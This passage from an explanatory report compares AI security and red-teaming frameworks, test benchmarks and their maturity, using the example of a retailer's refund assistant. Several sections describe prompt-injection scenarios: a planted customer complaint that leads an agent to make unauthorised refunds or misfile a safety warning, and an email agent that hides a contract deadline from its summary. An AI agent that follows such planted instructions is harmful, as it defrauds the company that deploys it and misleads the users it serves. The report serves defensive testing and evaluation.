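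A test therefore predicts best when the attacker, the setting and the number of attempts resemble the real ones. Under other conditions, it can still give some indication of which models are stronger. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, the Claude models were still the hardest to break overall and the open models were still among the easiest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, no longer ranked last.

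### The missing comparison with real losses

All these studies compare one test with another, but the retailer wants to know whether companies that test their systems lose less to attackers afterwards. The direct way to find out would be to follow systems tested under a framework, such as OWASP's AI Testing Guide, alongside similar untested systems and count the incidents in each group. The CAISI experiments, the Gray Swan competitions and the developers' system cards do not include such a comparison. OWASP's incident records cannot replace it, because they contain failures without a matching group of systems that had none.

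Such a study would be difficult to do well. Companies that pay for a red team probably also restrict their tools and train their staff, so a lower number of incidents might have little to do with the test. They also tend to keep better logs, which raises the number of incidents they detect. Suppose attackers succeed against 20 of 100 companies that test and 30 of 100 that don't. If the first group notices 90 per cent of successful attacks and the second only 40 per cent, the study will record 18 incidents among the testers and 12 among the others, and testing will appear to make companies less secure.

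A large company with many similar assistants could avoid most of this by choosing at random which ones to test first and keeping identical logs for all of them. An insurer could do the same across its customers. Until good figures of this kind exist, nobody can say how much loss a week of red teaming prevents, whether one framework prevents more than another, or whether cutting an attack's success rate from 2 per cent to 1 makes any difference to a determined fraudster. The case for testing depends on the reasonable assumption that a company will fix the weaknesses it finds before an attacker uses them.

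### What a fixed test is good for

Fixed tests are still the best way to notice that a system has become worse. The retailer can run the same 20 wordings after every change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. If the number of successful attacks rises from 4 in 200 to 40 in 200 on the day the supplier updates its model, the retailer learns that the system has become more vulnerable to these attacks, even if they are a year old. For this comparison, the attacks only need to stay the same; they don't need to represent every future attacker.

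Old attacks also remain in use. Dziemian and colleagues found that persuasion tricks that researchers had described well before the competition were still among the most successful. Even the least skilled fraudster can exploit an assistant that falls for a published attack. But resisting a published attack proves little about resisting the next one, and a fixed set of attacks gradually stops being informative. In 2025, the attacks in the benchmark from Gray Swan's first competition broke most models in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the benchmark because its models had resisted almost all of the attacks for several releases.

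The money the retailer loses may matter more than the attack success rate. That loss depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Suppose one assistant follows 0.5 per cent of planted instructions and can refund up to £2,000 at a time, while another follows 5 per cent but can refund no more than £50. Over 1,000 attempts, the first could cost the retailer £10,000 and the second £2,500, although the second follows planted instructions ten times as often. If the second assistant's refund tool also checks every order against the returns policy, the attacker gets almost nothing.

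Anthropic's browser tests support the same conclusion. Without added protection, Mythos 5 failed in 29.7 per cent of attempts. With Anthropic's strongest protection, which screens what the model reads and blocks dangerous actions, no attack in 129 scenarios succeeded against it. Choosing Sonnet 5 instead would have helped almost as much, since it failed in only 0.93 per cent of attempts without the protection. With the protection on, the choice of model hardly mattered, because none of the four models failed in more than 0.08 per cent of attempts. Protection helped less in the coding tests, where screening alone reduced Mythos 5's failure rate only from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent.

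After Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios under the same protection, The Decoder published an article with the hopeful title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even with that result, attacks could still succeed in about 2 per cent of similar scenarios. Schneier (2026) is more careful in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He considers prevention impossible in general but thinks developers are becoming much better at blocking particular cases.

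The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reached a similar view after a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. By the usual calculation, that result puts the success rate below about 0.05 per cent, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison still advises against deploying a system if a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Limits on tools work only when a programmer can state the harm as a rule, such as a maximum payment or a match between the order and the customer. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an assistant sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from its summary, so the user misses the deadline. Restricting the assistant's permissions would not prevent this, because marking email as read is part of its job. A planted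 complaint could similarly cause the retailer's assistant to file a safety warning about a power tool as a routine query. The retailer can test its refund limit by calling the tool directly, as if the model had already been deceived, but for the misfiled warning it has to test the model itself, using attacks as new and varied as it can manage.

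## How do the frameworks compare in scope and maturity?

The table compares the main frameworks as they stood in late 2026. "All four" means the model, the application, the infrastructure and the data.

| Framework and publisher | Kind | Latest version | Parts covered | Predictive AI | Agents | Test procedures | Pass criteria | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risk list | 2026 edition, August 2026 | Application, model, data | No | Partly | No | No | Free, open licence |
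| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risk list | 2026 edition, December 2025 | Agents and their tools | No | Yes | No | No | Free, open licence |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack catalogue | 5.1.0 (November 2025) or later | All four | Yes | Partly | No | No | Free |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attack taxonomy | 2025 edition | Model, application, data | Yes | Partly | No | No | Free |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Test guide | 1, November 2025 | All four | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly in words | Free, open licence |
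| OWASP AI Exchange | Guide to threats, controls and tests | Continuously updated | All four | Yes | Yes | Yes | Team judges the harm | Free, open licence |
| OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Red-teaming guide | 2025 | All four | Little | Partly | Checklists | No | Free, open licence |
| Cloud Security Alliance Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide | Red-teaming guide | May 2025 | Agents and their tools | No | Yes | Yes | No | Free |
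| OWASP AISVS | Verification standard | 1.0, 2026 | All four | Yes | Yes | Audit steps | Yes, for controls | Free, open licence |
| OWASP AIVSS | Severity score | 0.8, March 2026 | Agents | No | Yes | Scoring only | No | Free, open licence |
| Tenable's five steps | Exposure management | Unnumbered, by May 2026 | Infrastructure, accounts, staff use | As assets to find | As assets to find | No | No | Free to read; product sold |
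| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Management guidance | 1.0, January 2023 | Whole organisation | In general terms | In general terms | No | No | Free |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | December 2025 | All four | In general terms | In general terms | No | No | Free |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance standard | October 2026 | Model, application, data | Yes | Partly | No | No | Sold |
| garak, PyRIT, Inspect | Test tools | 0.15.0, 1.2.1, 0.3.271 | Model, application | Little | Inspect most | Yes, as software | They report a rate | Free, open source |
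| AgentDojo | Benchmark | 2024, later extended | Agents in simulated settings | No | Yes | Yes, as software | It reports a rate | Free, open source |

The ATLAS version comes from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI threats insurance policies cover. OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021) requires projects to publish documents under a Creative Commons or similar open licence, so a company can copy an OWASP test into its own manual if it follows the licence terms. A free document without an open licence costs nothing to read, but anyone who wants to adapt it should check the terms.

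The retailer has an agent and a fraud classifier, and only the AI Exchange and AISVS cover both in much detail. None of the frameworks combines a full attack procedure with a limit on how many attacks may succeed, so the retailer has to set the limit itself.

### Five checks of maturity

A framework can cover a great deal and still be too unfinished to rely on. Its maturity depends on the answers to five questions:

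1. Is there a stable release that a test report can cite by number or date?
2. Can outsiders see and influence revisions?
3. Would two competent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict?
4. Have people unconnected with the publisher documented their use of it?
5. Is there evidence that using it finds or prevents flaws?

The third matters because people have to apply the text. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that teams in the same company will interpret an ambiguous standard differently.

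| Framework | Stable release | Public revision | Objective criteria | Independent use | Finds or prevents flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
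| OWASP AI Exchange | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance guide | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| OWASP AISVS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| OWASP AIVSS | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Tenable's five steps | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
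| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| garak, PyRIT, Inspect | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| AgentDojo | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, finds |

In the last two columns, "no" means that published evidence is lacking. Companies may well have used these frameworks effectively without publishing the results. ISO/IEC 27090 has also had very little time to build up a record.

The AI Exchange is hard to judge by its releases. OWASP (2026) describes it as more than 300 pages of "constantly-evolving" guidance. Readers can edit a page, raise an issue or apply to become an author, which helps the guidance keep up with new attacks. However, the claim "tested according to the AI Exchange" in a report is ambiguous unless the testers saved a dated copy. The test tools do have version numbers, but these soon go out of date.

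AISVS gets a "yes" for objective criteria. Some of its wording is loose, but requirements such as a schedule for replacing an agent's keys leave assessors little room to disagree. The AI Testing Guide gets a "partly" because it leaves the team to set most limits.

Independent use of a risk list means classifying things with it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), an academic study of web security, organises its analysis around OWASP's 2025 LLM list, and the insurance study uses both OWASP lists and ATLAS. For a test guide, independent use means testing a system with it and publishing the results. People have summarised the AI Testing Guide and adapted it for AI agents, which shows interest in the guide but not how well it works. Consultants recommend AISVS but do not report completed assessments.

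AgentDojo has the best evidence of finding flaws, because CAISI, which had no part in building it, used it to hijack a leading model. The most successful attacks were new ones, though. AgentDojo also tests only one kind of attack, so its good marks apply to a narrow job. ATLAS gets a "no" on this check because its case studies show that attackers' techniques work, but not that testers find more flaws when they use the catalogue. Tenable gets a "partly" for its account of a customer that found 12 unapproved agents. Tenable is the seller, and the account is more about its product than the five steps.

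An inexpensive experiment could show whether the AI Testing Guide's procedures help good testers find more flaws than they would with a risk list alone. The organisers would put 20 known flaws into copies of the refund assistant and recruit a dozen testers of similar skill. Half would work from the guide and half from the risk list, and the organisers would count the flaws each person found in a week.

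### What OWASP's project labels mean

OWASP still classed the AI Testing Guide as an Incubator project in September 2026, while the AI Exchange is a self-described Flagship project. The two labels measure different things, so they don't show that the Exchange is several grades more mature.

OWASP's *Project Handbook*, which is marked as a draft, defines three maturity levels for projects. An Incubator project is still proving its ideas. A Lab project has produced something valuable and is reliable for most uses, though it may contain errors. A Production project is highly reliable and well documented. Flagship is a separate status that, according to the handbook, indicates a project's "strategic importance to the OWASP mission".

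In *Flagship status for two AI projects*, Springett (2025), then vice chair of the foundation's board, asked OWASP's project committee to consider promoting the AI Exchange, an Incubator project at the time, and the LLM Top 10, then a Lab project. Björn Kimminich replied after a committee meeting that Flagship status was separate from the maturity levels and that only the board could decide on it, because strategic or political factors might be involved. But Springett pointed out that the committee's charter told it to evaluate such requests.

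The case for promotion rested on influence and popularity. OWASP's director of projects mentioned the Exchange's importance for standards and legislation. For the LLM list, Scott Clinton reported a community of more than 10,000 and over 1,000 downloads a day. These are good reasons to support a project, but download counts don't show whether anyone tested a system or found a flaw.

Both promotions went through in March 2025. OWASP (2025) announced at the same time that the LLM list had become the GenAI Security Project, so the Flagship status applies to the whole project, including the list. That status doesn't show that a new document from the project is mature.

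The Incubator label is weak evidence too. According to an archived OWASP page, a project could apply to become a Lab project after finishing one deliverable, but could choose to remain an Incubator project. If that still holds, the AI Testing Guide's label may mean only that its leaders haven't applied. The label does at least show that OWASP has not vouched for the guide as reliable for most uses.

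### What the certification certifies

In September 2026, EXIN, a Dutch examination body, launched a certification connected with the AI Exchange. EXIN's *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026) describes it as proof that an individual can recognise attacks on AI systems and govern the use of those systems. It does not certify the AI Exchange or any system the holder has tested. The announcement also says that OWASP doesn't endorse certification providers, although Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, developed the course material.

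Candidates have 90 minutes to answer 40 multiple-choice questions without notes, and need 26 correct answers (65 per cent) to pass. According to EXIN, the questions describe realistic situations in which candidates must make a judgement. One of the six subject areas is testing, including how to run a red-team exercise from scoping to retest. A pass shows that somebody knows how an exercise should go, but the exam doesn't require them to run one. A retailer hiring a tester should therefore still ask for a redacted report of past work.

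EXIN acknowledges that the certificate is new and less recognised than older ones, but it is less careful about the law in its sales material. EXIN's *For enterprises and security teams* says that the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems have applied since August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. It also says that the Exchange contributed more than 40 pages to the Act's security guidance, but this material was for the supporting standard, not the text of the law.

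### What the coverage studies found

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is the study with the most numerical data. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They looked for any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, including instructions too vague to follow safely.

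The researchers identified 136 such concerns. Their consistency scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated each concern's probability and severity, and four industry experts reviewed a selection. The researchers kept a reviewed concern if at least three of the four experts accepted it.

Madhavan and colleagues report in their abstract that NIST's framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed. They count a concern as "unaddressed" if they rated its risk high or extremely high, so the percentage is the share of their own objections that they considered serious. It does not measure how many known attacks on AI the framework misses.

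The figures in the first version of the paper don't produce the percentages in its abstract either:

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share | Share in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 78 | 49 | 63% | Not given |
| NIST framework | 28 | 17 | 61% | 69% |

By these counts, the three documents are nearly equal. The paper's chapter on ALTAI also reports 28 concerns, 17 of them high, the same figures the table gives for NIST. Madhavan and colleagues kept both percentages in the abstract when they revised the paper in July 2025.

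Even with consistent figures, the measure would be a poor way to compare frameworks. If NIST corrected the 11 less serious problems and left the other 17, its "unaddressed" share would rise from 61 to 100 per cent. The researchers also marked the ICO toolkit down for recommending rather than requiring that organisations map their data flows, though the toolkit is voluntary. The study is useful for its collection of vague passages, such as a call for "appropriate" technical measures. Five careful readers largely agreed on where the problems were, which supports the "no" for NIST's framework under objective criteria. The study did not cover OWASP's or Tenable's frameworks, so its percentages cannot be used to rank them.

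CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), the review by the Coalition for Secure AI, covers more of the frameworks that testers use but gives no scores. Its verdicts are those of practitioners from companies including Cisco, Amazon, Google and Trend Micro:

| Framework | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI companion | Strongest foundation for managing risk systematically | Few specifics on implementation |
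| MITRE ATLAS | Documents attackers' methods well | Lacks defensive countermeasures |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Advice that teams can act on at once | Narrow; fits poorly with company-wide risk management |
| AWS Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Helps decide who is responsible for what | Little practical detail |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | More than 1,000 risks | Minimal advice on reducing them |

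CoSAI approved the review on 14 July 2025, before version 1 of the AI Testing Guide, version 1.0 of AISVS and the 2026 edition of the LLM list came out. The review called for standardised ways to test how robust a model is, which the AI Testing Guide now partly provides. It also called for shared baselines of acceptable behaviour, which are still largely missing, and for frameworks to converge instead of multiplying. The SANS Institute reports that OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI and others have agreed to coordinate their work through a forum called MOSAIC.

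Several other comparisons reach similar conclusions, but they appear in publications that introduce their own frameworks. A framework's author naturally compares rivals on the qualities the new one was built to have. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) finds that ATLAS lacks an assessment workflow and that the LLM list has no method that covers a system's whole life, and then offers both. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, writes that existing frameworks each cover "one slice of the work" and presents a matrix that he co-authored to connect them. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, rates both OWASP lists as covering its subject partially and NIST's risk framework as not covering it at all.

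These comparisons also disagree about ATLAS. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that ATLAS does not prescribe controls, while *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) says it provides a vocabulary of mitigations. Both can be right, since a framework can name mitigations without telling companies to adopt them. But a reader who saw only a "yes" or "no" in a table would get a different answer from each paper.

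*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with six security goals. None of the seven covered what the paper calls service integrity from the customer's side. This requires that the customer's answers come from the contracted model, or from one whose answers are statistically almost the same, and that the bill match the published price for the usage. A reseller could break the first condition by quietly substituting a cheaper model, and all the retailer's test results would then apply to a model it no longer used.

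Researchers have also neglected the problem. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of AI services and found that 44.2 per cent dealt with how the model behaves, for example under prompt injection. Only 13.3 per cent dealt with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The real imbalance is probably larger, because they sampled the studies of model behaviour but searched the other areas more thoroughly.

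### A mature framework and a mature organisation

OWASP also published a maturity model in June 2026, but it rates organisations, not frameworks. As Infosecurity Magazine (2026) explains, a company first identifies which of six types of AI use it has, from AT0, tools that employees adopt without approval, to AT5, agents the company built itself. It then places its governance on one of four levels:

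| Level | How the company governs its agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | No recognition that agents bring their own risks |
| 1 | Pilot projects with general AI policies and occasional red teaming |
| 2 | Formal policies, a named owner and human approval of high-impact decisions, but only periodic monitoring |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring, automatic enforcement and a way to halt agents |

The retailer's assistant is AT5. The retailer is roughly at Level 2 if an employee approves large refunds, someone is responsible for the assistant, and the team reviews its logs every month. A company that does little besides hiring a red team once a year may still be at Level 1, even if the red team is excellent, because nobody monitors its AI systems between tests. If a company's governance lags behind what it has deployed, OWASP advises investing in better controls or reducing the agent's permissions and autonomy.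 For example, the retailer could require approval for every refund until its monitoring improves.

These levels are easy to confuse with those in AISVS, where Level 2 is a set of requirements for a system. Level 2 here describes how a company supervises its agents, so a retailer can meet Level 2 in AISVS without reaching Level 2 here. An organisation's level also doesn't depend on whether the test guide it chose is an Incubator project.

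### Choosing for three users

The team building the refund assistant can use immature frameworks because if a procedure in the AI Testing Guide is badly designed, the team loses only an afternoon before trying another. It should use the AISVS Level 2 requirements while designing the refund tool, use ASVS for the website, and check its threat map against both OWASP lists. For testing, it can use the AI Testing Guide's planted-instruction and permission tests and the AI Exchange's evasion procedure for the fraud classifier, and run the repeated attacks in Inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide is worth adding for its tests of temporary permissions and memory. AIVSS can wait until the team has enough findings to need sorting. A team with only a week should skip most of this, confirm that the refund tool rejects ineligible orders whatever the model requests, and then plant the complaint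 200 times.

A buyer of a hosted model has less access to it, and so has more need of a contract. ETSI's standard is a useful source of clauses, especially if the buyer makes an obligation of the standard's recommendation that developers share test findings. The buyer should also ask under what conditions any tests were run. AgentDojo can help the buyer compare two candidates for an agent if both are run under the same conditions. Tenable's steps are useful for finding forgotten keys and unapproved accounts on the buyer's side.

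None of this would reveal a substituted model. Zhou and colleagues found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against a provider requires that provider's cooperation, so the contract should name the exact model version and require notice of changes. As a rough check, the buyer can also ask a reseller's service and the original developer's service the same yes-or-no question 100 times each, with identical settings. If one answers yes 70 times and the other 40, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could be a different model, a hidden system prompt or a filter, but the buyer would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

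An auditor needs stable wording and objective criteria above all, because a vague test can produce a wrong verdict that other people then rely on. AISVS 1.0 is the best starting point, and the auditor should cite each requirement by version. The auditor should add ETSI's standard if the client claims to follow it. Once prEN 18282 is final, the auditor should add that too if the client has a high-risk system in the EU. The AI Exchange is a good source of attacks to ask about, but a poor criterion unless the auditor and client agree on a dated copy. AIVSS scores are useful as the client's own opinion of severity if the inputs are included.

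The auditor needs to see attack results as well as evidence of controls. If the client has documented only that the assistant was "tested against the OWASP Top 10", the auditor should ask for the edition and the test conditions. Without those, the auditor should record the attack testing as unverified, even if all the testers are certified.
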